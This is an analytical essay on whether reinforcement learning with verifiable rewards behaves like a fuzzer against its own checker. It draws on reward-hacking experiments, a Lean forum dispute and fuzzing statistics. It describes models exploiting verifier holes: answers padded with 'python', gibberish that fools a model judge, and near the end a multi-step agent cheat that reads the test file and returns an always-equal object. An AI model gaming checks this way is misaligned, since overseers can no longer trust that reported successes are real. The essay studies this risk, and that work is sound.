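# Reinforcement learning as adversarial search against its own verifier

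## The argument and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having an automatic checker decide which answers earn reward. The checker can be a few lines of code that compare a final number with an answer key, a set of unit tests for a program, a proof assistant, or a second language model acting as judge. The name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checkers, attributes the method's appeal to a reward that costs little, needs no human labels and, many researchers assumed, is hard to game.

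That last assumption is in dispute. The checker is a program or a model, it has faults, and a wrong answer that it accepts earns the same reward as a right one. One argument holds that RLVR therefore works like a fuzzer, a program that feeds software generated inputs until something breaks, and that at sufficient scale it will find whatever faults the checker has. The opposing view is that a well-built checker has no faults that RLVR could find in practice.

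### How the loop works

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs, so it may write four different solutions when given the same question four times. Each solution is a *rollout*. A program called the *verifier* extracts the final number from each rollout, compares it with 79.637 and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

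An algorithm, often GRPO or a close variant, then uses the rewards to change the model. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one rollout in a group of four is right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right rollout scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training step makes the right rollout more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Egashira and colleagues ran up to 500 such steps, with 64 questions and 256 rollouts in each. With a correct verifier, their models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

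Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the same loop to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. The model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, and training checks them against the known answer. It then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely, including those in mistaken steps, because only the output as a whole is graded.

Egashira and colleagues then broke the verifier on purpose. One version accepted any output that contained the word "python", whatever the answer. Suppose one of the three wrong rollouts contains the word. Two rollouts now have a reward of 1, and the average is 0.5. Both score +1, so the wrong rollout is reinforced as strongly as the right one, which scores less than it did before. In the actual runs, the policy learned to write imitation Python code followed by an invented printout, which gave −33.054 for the sum above. Gupta and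 Joshi give the resulting accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with the correct verifier.

A *soundness hole* is a set of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, in this case all the wrong answers containing "python". An *exploit* is an output that earns reward through such a hole. Real verifiers have unintended holes. For example, one audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger.

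### Soundness, completeness and random error

A verifier is *sound* if it accepts only correct answers and *complete* if it accepts all of them. It can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, at least 99% of the answers accepted by answer-matching rules for mathematics are correct, but on average the rules recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers, partly because "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings. Language-model judges tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Experimenters have got some of them to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

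The two failures have different consequences. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can ask for another attempt after a wrong rejection, but after a wrong acceptance it may build on the error and amplify it. A low average error rate gives less protection than it seems to, for a reason given in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025). If a step fails the check, a reasoner can back up and try different steps until one passes. The error rate is an average over one distribution of attempts, but the reasoner is now drawing repeatedly from another. RLVR does this retrying in bulk. It also changes the policy after each success, so that the next batch contains more of whatever passed.

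A hole is worse than random error, too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, modelled random error as a coin flip: a wrong answer passes with probability ρ₀ and a right answer fails with probability ρ₁, whatever the answer looks like. The expected reward is then

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × r*

where r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With both rates at 20%, wrong answers earn 0.2 on average and right answers 0.8. Right answers still come out ahead. GRPO's subtraction of the group average removes the constant ρ₀, and learning goes in the correct direction on a weaker signal. When Egashira and colleagues added random error at rates of 20% and 50%, training took longer and ended in much the same place. The tolerance has limits, since one Llama model in Gupta and Joshi's survey collapsed when researchers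 flipped the rewards on 30% of questions.

The coin-flip model assumes that nothing in an answer changes the odds that the verifier misjudges it, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase which fools the verifier breaks this assumption. Inside a hole, a wrong answer earns the same reward of 1 as a right answer, and the policy can learn to give more such answers. The error rate at the start of training is then a poor guide to what follows. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer within a set relative distance of the truth. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, almost every rollout scored the same as its neighbours, and learning stalled. The researchers then halved the accepted range by keeping only the answers on one side of the truth. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained on it did worse.

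### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The verifier has a soundness hole.
2. In the course of training, the policy produces an output that falls into the hole.
3. The reward for that output makes outputs of its kind more common.
4. Nobody repairs the hole before that happens.

The conclusion is that training finds the exploit and keeps it. Premises 1 and 2 support the first part of this claim, and premises 3 and 4 support the second. Any of the four can be false while the others are true.

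Short statements of the argument tend to merge its steps. In *OpenAI's o3* (2025), a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert wrote that over-optimization happens when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from, and that the optimizer then finds bugs there. "Stronger" here has to mean both that the optimizer samples the bug and that the reward it gets is enough to change its behavior.

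Premise 3 does not automatically follow from the GRPO formula, although it appears to. Gupta and Joshi describe training on MBPP, a set of small programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The policy was already being rewarded for some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward. Yet the amount of false acceptance did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer.

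One reason to grant Premise 4 is that a successful exploit looks like progress on a reward curve. Karpathy recalled a training run, scored by a language-model judge, in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved every math problem it was given. The outputs began sensibly but trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge gave full marks. The developers could see this only by reading the outputs.

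None of the four premises is about what the model intends. Beren Millidge, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), objects to the word "hacking" because the model is finding the maximum of the reward function it has, and nothing in training indicates that its developers dislike where that maximum lies. Training indicates the opposite, since it makes each exploit that earns reward more likely. An exploit can therefore begin as an honest mistake that the verifier failed to catch, and a model may be exploiting a hole even if its written reasoning contains no plan to cheat.

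### The dispute on the Lean forum

The sharpest disagreement over premise 1 took place in May 2025 on the users' chat forum for Lean, a proof assistant in which people or models write mathematical proofs as code. Forum members were discussing what to do about a flaw that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had just exploited in the way its developers used Lean. A small core program in Lean, the *kernel*, makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid, so if any verifier is free of holes, it should be one like this.

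In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) observed that the recent theorem-proving models all take their reward directly from the proof checker. That works if the checker is perfect. If it has a flaw, he wrote, "with sufficient exploration the models will find it", and they will keep using it because they are rewarded for the number of theorems that pass. He expected "a constant arms race". He advised accepting that checkers will sometimes contain bugs and designing the training around that, for instance by planting theorems known to be false.

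Jason Rute, a researcher in machine theorem proving, questioned whether there would always be bugs. He argued that, when checking is done properly, only a small amount of code is open to attack, and many experts have inspected it. Developers can also add independent checkers, occasionally translate proofs into other logical systems, and formally verify the kernel. In his account, the DeepSeek trouble came from trusting Lean's front end, the layer that turns source code into something the kernel can check. The front end had dropped a theorem, and the missing proof caused no kernel error. Two standard additions would have caught it: a check on which axioms a proof uses, and a comparison of the theorem before and after. He thought that if such tools were in general use, the problem would largely go away unless a model found "a true bug in the actual kernel" or did something equally extreme.

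Rute and GasStationManager disagreed less than their tone suggests. Rute did not deny that a model would find a flaw within its reach, but he doubted that a carefully built checker would have one. They were not arguing about intent, since Rute suggested that the model might have "thought" its step was legitimate. He also granted that "perfect trust is hard" and that people should keep looking for the weakest link. GasStationManager conceded the next day that trusting only the kernel and the standard axioms might be enough, for now.

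Rute still worried that nobody would be notified if a training run broke its own checker, and that users would want to trust more than the kernel. Some would want `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a statement by running compiled code. Allowing it adds Lean's compiler to the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Two weeks later he found that 11 published solutions from another model, Kimina-Prover, already used the command. The one he examined more closely seemed harmless, since it used the command to count the elements of a small set. But Rute's case is about a small inspected core, and some of the proofs then in circulation depended on a larger one.

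By 2026 the disagreement had shifted to a different premise. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a wager for $256, two formal-methods practitioners named Max and Thomas agree that more soundness bugs will turn up in Lean and that AI systems will exploit them. Max calls such hacks "inevitable-seeming". Thomas answers that "Lean is finite", so even a very capable model has a limited number of places to hide one. They are betting on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement of the theorem, and then hold up for at least 48 hours while experienced Lean programmers discuss it. Thomas is relying on people to catch the exploit afterwards, so his position depends mainly on premise 4, whereas Rute's depended mainly on premise 1.

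### Three readings of "training will find it"

GasStationManager's phrase "with sufficient exploration" leaves open how much is sufficient, and the claim changes a good deal with the answer.

The first reading, that training finds every hole, can hold only in the limit. Millidge writes that patching the reward function is doomed "in the limit of infinite optimization power", but allows in the same essay that this limit may be very far away. In his example, a Go program that plays for reward could in theory win by attacking the computer that keeps the score, but that strategy may be so far from ordinary play that it is "effectively unreachable". A full run in Egashira and colleagues' set-up has 128,000 rollouts. If the policy hit a particular hole at a constant rate of once per billion outputs, the chance of sampling it at least once in such a run would be about 1 in 8,000.

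The second reading is that training finds every *reachable* hole. This claim is empty if "reachable" only means "found in the end", because every exploit that appears would confirm it and every unused hole would count as unreachable. Gupta and Joshi's term raises a similar difficulty. They call an error exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, but someone still has to define "often enough" before seeing the result.

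Here a hole is *reachable* if a training run, within its budget, samples it often enough for reward to reinforce it. How often the run samples and rewards it can be estimated from two quantities that are measurable without knowing how the run turned out. The *propensity* is the probability that the policy produces the given kind of output, and the *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs of that kind that the verifier accepts. Their product is the *exposure*, which multiplied by the number of rollouts per step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. For example, a propensity of 1 in 10,000, a false-acceptance rate of one half, and 256 rollouts per step give 0.0128 expected rewarded exploits per step, or about six in 500 steps. Whether six is enough depends on a threshold that has to be set before the run starts.

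The propensity can change for reasons unrelated to the hole, because a policy that improves at its task also writes different outputs. An estimate from the untrained model will miss holes that the policy can exploit only later in training. A comparison run in which the exploit earns nothing would catch them, but it requires a second run and a verifier good enough to withhold the reward.

Egashira and colleagues made the simpler measurement. Before training, they drew 10,240 outputs from the base model, counted how often various three-token phrases occurred, and kept those with a frequency between 5% and 15% as candidate triggers. Even at 5%, a phrase appears about a dozen times in each batch of 256, which is reachable by any reasonable threshold. Many of these triggers became more common once the verifier rewarded them. Others became rarer during training, and these were among the less frequent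 phrases and those that tended to accompany worse answers. Because they measured reachability in advance, their results can test the second reading, which fails here as a universal claim, at premise 3.

On the third reading, any large run finds some hole. This can be true where the first reading is false. If a verifier has twenty holes and a run has an independent 10% chance of finding each, the chance that it finds at least one is 88%, although most of the holes stay unused. The result depends on the number of holes, which varies enormously between verifiers. Millidge argues that this number grows with the range of actions open to the model, so long tasks in rich software environments offer far more exploits than anyone can patch by hand. Karpathy considers it "almost guaranteed" that training against a language-model judge will turn up inputs that fool it. He told Patel that ten or twenty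 steps might be safe, but not a hundred or a thousand, and that a judge retrained on these inputs can be fooled by new ones, though they probably become harder to find. A small inspected kernel is the hardest case for this reading. One large run against such a kernel would refute the reading if an audit of the accepted outputs found no exploit.

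## How a fuzzer works and how far reinforcement learning resembles one

The three readings assume different amounts of search, and researchers have measured the resources that one kind of search, fuzzing, requires. Miller and colleagues wrote the first fuzzer, Fuzz, in the early 1990s to find out how reliable UNIX programs were. Most of the measurements below come from two of its successors. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) tests whole programs, and Google's LibFuzzer tests parts of them.

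### A fuzzing campaign

Suppose the target is a library that reads images. The user gives AFL a few valid pictures, called *seeds*, which go into a queue. AFL then repeats a loop:

1. It takes a file from the queue.
2. It makes many altered copies, for example by flipping bits, adding small numbers, inserting values such as 0 or the largest possible integer, or splicing files together.
3. It runs the library on each copy, with limits on time and memory.
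4. If the library crashes, AFL saves the copy for a person to investigate.
5. If the copy made the library run code in a way that no earlier file had, AFL adds it to the queue. It throws the remaining copies away.

Step 5 is *coverage feedback*. Before the campaign, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch in the library to record which block of code ran after which, and roughly how often. A loop that runs twice instead of once counts as new, but one that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. AFL keeps any file that causes something new, though it has no model of what the code is for.

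*Technical Details*, AFL's original design notes, which its successor AFL++ still publishes, compares fuzzing with and without coverage feedback on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to text files. The only seed was a dummy text file. Without feedback, fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code and at best produced the first four bytes of a valid edit list. With feedback and a comparable amount of fuzzing, AFL reached 1,765 blocks and built an edit list with four separate parts.

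### The four-byte example

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) explains the difference with a program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". The program checks the characters in order and stops at the first one that doesn't match.

Each character can take 256 values, so a blind guess succeeds once in 256⁴ = 2³² tries, or about 4.3 billion. With coverage feedback, the first input that starts with "b" opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and then only has to find the "a". Each character takes about 256 tries, and because the fuzzer finds them one at a time, the tries add instead of multiplying, for a total of about 1,024.

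The figure of 1,024 assumes that the fuzzer always changes the character in the right position. In the version by Böhme and his co-authors, the fuzzer picks the position at random, so each stage takes 1,024 tries and the crash takes about 4,096. An ordinary fuzzer also spends tries on the wrong files in its queue, and in a later talk Böhme (2023) put the total at about 10,000.

The saving depends on how the program is written. If it compared all four characters in one operation, no branch would open until the whole word was right, and coverage feedback would not help. Blind search can still outperform guided search when inputs are quick to generate. Böhme's machine generates four billion of them in 6.3 seconds. Each training run by Egashira and colleagues had 128,000 rollouts, and that many blind guesses would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of hitting "bad!".

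### Feedback

RLVR is closer to the blind fuzzer than to a modern one in how little it learns from a failure. The usual reward is a single bit. If "bad!" were the exploit, "bad?" and "qqqq" would both earn 0, although "bad?" is only one character off. The policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every rollout earns 0. If an exploit needs four unusual steps and earns no reward until the last, the policy therefore has to produce all four in one rollout before training can reinforce any of them. For such exploits, the comparison with a modern fuzzer overstates what training can do, and premise 2 is weaker than it looks.

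Some rewards are more informative because they give partial credit. If a coding task's reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that hard-codes the answer to one test out of ten gets a tenth of the reward, and the policy can add the other nine one at a time. The policy can also learn part of an exploit from honest work. If it learns to open and read the files around it because this helps with real bugs, it has also learned the first step of any exploit that starts by reading the test file.

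A search needs no intermediate feedback to find a flaw that many answers exploit. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checkers and ran simple optimizers against them. The optimizers saw only the reward, not the checker's code. They found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials with a faulty mathematics checker, and within four queries in all 100. One optimizer, which repeatedly kept and altered the best-scoring answers, ended with an average reward of 0.967, while a stricter checker accepted only 15.4% of its answers. But Ray's optimizers drew from a fixed pool of answer templates that already contained many exploits. The experiment therefore shows that one bit of feedback is enough to amplify an exploit that is already common among the proposed answers, but not how a rare exploit would become common.

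One-bit rewards can also stop providing a learning signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports on 4-billion-parameter models that learned to explain the decisions of a rule-based program. Some of the runs rewarded only the outcome. That verifier had a large hole, since it ranked faithful explanations above unfaithful ones no better than chance. Yet its rewards levelled off within a few steps and learning stalled, as it did with the tolerant verifier of Egashira and colleagues. The hole remains in such a run, but the reward no longer pushes the policy towards it or away from it.

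### Proposals

A language model's largest advantage over AFL is that its proposals are better than AFL's nearly blind mutations. The model is trained on code, documentation and published accounts of bugs, and its outputs are mostly text that makes some sense. Good proposals can substitute for the coverage feedback that a fuzzer uses. For example, "bad!" is an ordinary English exclamation. If a model wrote it in one answer out of 100,000, a run of 128,000 rollouts would contain it about once.

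Fuzzing researchers have been adding language models to their tools for this reason. *LLMs are All You Need?* (2025), a study of fuzzing for the programming language Mojo, describes an earlier system called TitanFuzz, in which a language model writes the first test programs and then varies them. The study also predicts that a model that has learned from past bugs will modify the code that triggered them or write new code that follows the same pattern. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) uses reasoning models to mutate inputs in a coverage-guided fuzzer but keeps the coverage feedback.

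In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Coverage feedback could not help at that point, because the line was no longer new. The tools still needed an input that reached it under the right conditions. Anthropic also reported flaws in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old and one 27 years old. By June the price had fallen. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* put the cost of one such analysis, by the company depthfirst, at $1,000, about a tenth of the cost of a Mythos run.

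The two methods also work together. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) credits Mythos Preview with finding an error in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders, and a fuzzer produced the input that triggers it.

These results make the fuzzer argument stronger than it was when fuzzers flipped bits, but by less than the headlines suggest, because the models were looking for bugs. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview finds and exploits them "when directed by a user to do so". During RLVR, the prompt asks for a solution to a task, and the model usually can't see the verifier's code. The FFmpeg results show that a model can have the knowledge an exploit requires, but not how likely it is to use that knowledge in ordinary attempts at a task.

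If the policy can read the verifier, as a coding agent can when the test files are in its working directory, it more closely resembles a *white-box fuzzer*, which analyses the target's code and works out an input for each path through it. The four-byte program has only five paths, so a white-box fuzzer that tries them in random order needs about three inputs to find the crash, by Böhme's count.

Language models also miss some faults that fuzzers find. A fuzzer routinely produces broken files and stray control characters, but a model solving an algebra problem almost never does, so training is less likely than AFL to find a fault that only such an input can reach. Training is more likely to find faults that lie close to normal answers. When Ray tested math-verify, an open-source mathematics checker, it accepted all ten test answers that mentioned the right value in passing but never marked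 it as final. A model can write an answer like that without trying to fool the checker.

### Memory

When an input file reaches new code, AFL saves that exact file in a queue. New files don't automatically replace old ones, so an input found in the first hour is still available a month later. For most targets the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries.

An RLVR run normally has no such archive. It uses each rollout for one or a few updates and then discards it, leaving only a small change in the policy's weights. If an exploit turns up once in 128,000 rollouts, that change may be too small to produce it again, and later updates can undo the change. Training has to find an exploit repeatedly before the policy learns to use it regularly, whereas a fuzzer only has to find a bug once. This counts against premise 3 for rare exploits.

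For exploits that work on many tasks, a model's weights are a better memory than a fuzzer's saved inputs. A file that crashes an image library is of little use against a database, but a weight update made after one question also changes the answers to later ones, so a model can use a general exploit to earn reward across the whole training set. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "python", their models did not have to rediscover the trick for every sum.

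### Diversity

The queue also keeps a fuzzer's search broad, because it can hold files that have nothing in common. The AFL++ notes mention earlier fuzzers that kept a single test case and improved it step by step. In the author's tests, this greedy method was not substantially better than blind fuzzing.

RLVR is greedy in much the same sense. Probabilities sum to one, so when reward makes one kind of output more likely, others become less likely. A policy that solves most of its problems without exploiting the verifier after 100 steps will produce fewer unusual outputs by step 400.

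Fuzzers have a version of this problem, which their developers correct for. When Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury ran AFL on a small program for ten minutes, 30% of the paths it found were each taken by only one input, while 10% were each taken by between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs. They changed AFL to spend more effort on inputs that take rarely used paths. In 24 hours, the new version found six unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed. RLVR does the opposite, since the policy makes most of its attempts in the style it is already most likely to produce.

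This narrowing weakens both the claim that training finds every hole and the claim that a large run finds at least one, because later rollouts explore less than early ones. How much it protects a verifier depends on what the policy narrows to. If an exploit starts earning reward before honest solutions do, the narrowing concentrates the search on the exploit.

### Reporting

When a fuzzer finds a bug, the developer learns about it. AFL saves the crashing input, filters out duplicates, and leaves the developer with a file that reproduces the fault. The developer fixes the fault, and the search moves on to the next bug.

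In RLVR the same event, which Ray calls a "silent false positive", appears in the log as a correct answer. Fuzzing avoids this when a separate detector, such as the operating system or an added tool that watches for memory errors, reports the failure. Without such a detector, fuzzing has the same weakness. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that a fuzzer could trigger an attack that gives a user forbidden privileges and not detect it. RLVR has this weakness by default because the verifier is both the program under attack and the only detector.

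This difference helps the argument most because it supports premise 4. Without an outside detector, a run can keep using a hole for thousands of steps. A developer can add a detector, for example by scoring the same rollouts with verifiers that the policy never trained on. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends this method.

When exploits go unnoticed, the search also finds fewer holes. A fuzzer finds many bugs partly because developers keep fixing the ones it has already found. A policy that has found an exploitable hole already collects the full reward, so nothing in the reward favours looking for a second. Closing the first hole would restart the search, but if nobody is monitoring the run and the verifier has twenty holes, the policy may well exploit one heavily and never touch the other nineteen.

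### What more machines buy

A fuzzing run ten times larger does not find anything like ten times as many holes, although the phrase "at sufficient scale" suggests that it would. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four CPU-years of data from almost three hundred open-source programs, running LibFuzzer on 263 from Google's public fuzzing service and 25 with known vulnerabilities, and AFL on six others. In their study, doubling the machines means doubling the inputs per minute. They estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the time stamps of their campaigns, not by running larger clusters. The rescaling assumes that every machine shares its finds with all the others without any overhead, so their estimates overstate what extra machines can do.

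Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. In one benchmark, 166 campaigns that ended in a crash took one machine just under six hours and would take 512 machines less than a minute. Finding additional bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each further bug multiplied the number needed by some factor.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was fuzzing its own and other software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose these machines run for a month and find nothing new. Google then rents a hundred times as many, 2.5 million, and finds five critical bugs, which it repairs. To find five more in a month, an attacker would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines. Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding even one with twice Google's 2.5 million at no more than about 15%. That seems too low on their own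 assumptions, since five bugs per hundredfold increase come to about 0.75 per doubling. Even at that rate, adding 2.5 million machines would yield less than one bug on average.

The explanation is that bugs differ enormously in how likely an input is to trigger them. If bug *i* has probability pᵢ per input, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term stays near 0 while n is far below 1/pᵢ and is close to 1 once n is well above it. If ten bugs have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 10 billion, a million inputs find 5.7 of them on average, ten million find 6.7, and a hundred million find 7.7. Each tenfold increase in inputs finds about one more bug. If all ten had a probability of one in a million, the first million inputs would find 6.3 on average and ten million would find nearly all of them. Böhme and Falk state that their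 law depends on a wide spread of probabilities and fails when all bugs are equally likely or when only one is left.

The programs they tested did have such a spread. With 20 seconds of fuzzing on one machine, LibFuzzer found a vulnerability in the network library c-ares in all twenty runs. It never found the vulnerabilities in two other libraries, however many machines they simulated. The curve was not always smooth. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library libxml2, coverage jumped after a long quiet stretch and then grew at a different rate.

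If the holes in a verifier are spread in a similar way, the law implies that going from 128,000 rollouts to 1.28 million would add about as many holes as going from 12,800 to 128,000 did. Finding every hole would then take an astronomical number of rollouts, which favours Rute's side of the dispute. But the likeliest holes take very few rollouts to find, so a small run may be enough to exploit a verifier that nobody has attacked before. This is an analogy, since Böhme and Falk measured parsers and media libraries, not verifiers.

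One of the practitioners they asked for comments, Cornelius Aschermann, replied that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can cut the effort needed to find it "by orders of magnitude". This is the more important point for RLVR, because both regularities assume that the fuzzer stays the same, and a stronger base model is a different fuzzer. It may raise some pᵢ from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which no realistic number of extra rollouts would achieve. "Scale" in the argument can mean more rollouts or a better model, and the exponential growth in effort applies only to rollouts. The FFmpeg flaw is an example, since a different kind of searcher exposed it.

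### What a clean run proves

A fuzzing campaign that finds no bugs still leaves some *residual risk*, the probability that the next input would expose one. Statisticians have two simple ways to estimate it.

The first applies when n independent trials are all clean. A bug that occurs with probability p per trial stays hidden throughout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true probability is at most 3/n. After 128,000 clean rollouts the bound is 1 in 43,000. The next 128,000 rollouts could therefore still contain three exploits on average, and a run a hundred times larger could contain 300.

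The second, the Good-Turing estimate, uses more of the data. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Suppose a tester sorts 100,000 inputs by the path they take through a program, and 20 paths occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input takes a new path is 20/100,000, or 1 in 5,000.

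It may seem odd that paths seen once should carry information about paths never seen. The reason is a short calculation. A path with probability pᵢ occurs exactly once in n trials with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all paths and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly the probability that the last trial takes a path that the n − 1 trials before it all missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. If a bug counts as a species of its own and none has appeared, the probability of finding one with the next input is at most the probability of finding anything new.

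For a fuzzer that does not adapt, the estimate overstates the remaining risk. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the error can be large when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces at once. In the paper's example, the first input covers 23 pieces, and the formula returns a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain something seen only once. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. A tester relying on the older estimate would waste seven times as much time before deciding to stop.

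Both methods need someone to recognise a failure. The 3/n bound requires n clean trials, but the reward log of an RLVR run cannot show that a trial was clean, so somebody has to check the accepted outputs by other means. Böhme adds a second limit in *Assurance in Software Testing*: the estimate covers only the bugs that the fuzzer used could trigger. If a fault in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, the estimate excludes that fault no matter how many clean trials there are. Likewise, trials of a policy trained to write plain text give no estimate for the same model with a command line.

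If the five million executions of the FFmpeg line had been independent trials, which is a generous assumption, the bound would put the chance of triggering the flaw below about 1 in 1.7 million per execution. That could be correct for the tools that ran them, but it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which drew its inputs from a different distribution.

### Why the estimates fail during training

In RLVR the distribution of outputs changes during the run. Suppose an exploit has a propensity of one in a million during the first 100 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. An auditor who reads all 25,600 outputs will most likely find nothing and report an upper bound of 3/25,600, or about 1 in 8,500, which is correct at that point. Now suppose the policy learns to write longer solutions with more code, and as a side effect the propensity rises tenfold every 100 steps. In the last 100 steps of a 500-step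 run, the propensity is 1 in 100, about 85 times the auditor's bound, and the policy produces the exploit about 256 times.

The Good-Turing estimate can also mislead when the policy narrows. The outputs become more alike and fewer appear only once, so the estimate falls. The search looks finished when it has only become repetitive, and a later shift in the policy can produce outputs that the sample never included. Pooling the rollouts from all 500 steps does not help, because the pool describes an average of 500 policies, none of which the run will use again.

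Fuzzers that learn from coverage have a milder form of the same problem. In *STADS*, Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate even though AFL adapts. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators made for a fixed distribution systematically and substantially underestimate the risk, because the probability of hitting a given error rises during the campaign. A campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated safety level. They developed estimators that correct for this.

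No such correction carries over directly to RLVR, where training makes an output more likely because the verifier accepted it. Once an exploit has been sampled, the next update increases its probability. AFL, by contrast, keeps inputs because they reach new code, whether or not a bug is nearby.

A clean audit of the starting policy would still be informative if developers could limit how much more likely any output becomes during training. If no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of c, the bound becomes 3c/n. But growth compounds, so 1% per step multiplies a probability by about 145 over 500 steps, which raises a bound of 1 in 43,000 to about 1 in 300. The probability of a rewarded exploit can grow much faster than that.

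## How likely training is to sample a rare exploit

The 3/n bound goes from a clean sample to an unknown probability. Premise 2 needs the same calculation in the other direction. Suppose every rollout has the same small probability p of being a particular exploit, independently of the others. All N rollouts miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺ

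The product pN is the expected number of hits. If it is well below 1, the run will probably miss the exploit, and if it is well above 1, a miss is very unlikely.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a realistic N. It draws 16 rollouts for each of 48 questions at every training step, which makes 768 rollouts per step and 76,800 in a hundred steps. Over those hundred steps, an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability per rollout has an expected 0.077 hits and about a 7% chance of appearing at least once. In a billion rollouts, it has an expected 1,000 hits and is practically certain to appear.

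| Probability per rollout | Chance of a hit in 76,800 rollouts | Chance of a hit in 1 billion rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | certain, in effect |
| 1 in a million | 7% | certain, in effect |
| 1 in a billion | 0.008% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000008% | 0.1% |

At 768 rollouts per step, a billion rollouts would take 1.3 million steps, whereas ProRL v2, an openly released model known for its long training, was trained for 3,000. At the same batch size, 3,000 steps would give 2.3 million rollouts and a 90% chance of hitting the one-in-a-million exploit at least once. So on these assumptions, a long run of ordinary size probably finds exploits of about that rarity but is very unlikely to find exploits a thousand times rarer. Böhme and Falk's law for fuzzers comes from the same formula, summed over many bugs.

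### Exploits that need several steps

Some exploits are a single phrase, while others take several steps. Suppose a coding agent can cheat its checker by looking for the test file, opening it, noticing that the checker uses Python's equality operator, defining an object that counts as equal to everything, and returning that object as its answer. If the five steps are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A billion rollouts would then have a one-in-a-million chance of containing it.

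The search needs far fewer rollouts if the checker rewards each step of the exploit. The first step turns up about once in 1,000 rollouts, and training then makes it common. The next step takes about another 1,000 rollouts, and so on. Finding all the steps takes about 5,000 rollouts, or seven training steps of 768 rollouts each, plus the time training needs to make each one common. The exploit's steps play the same role as the characters in the four-byte example.

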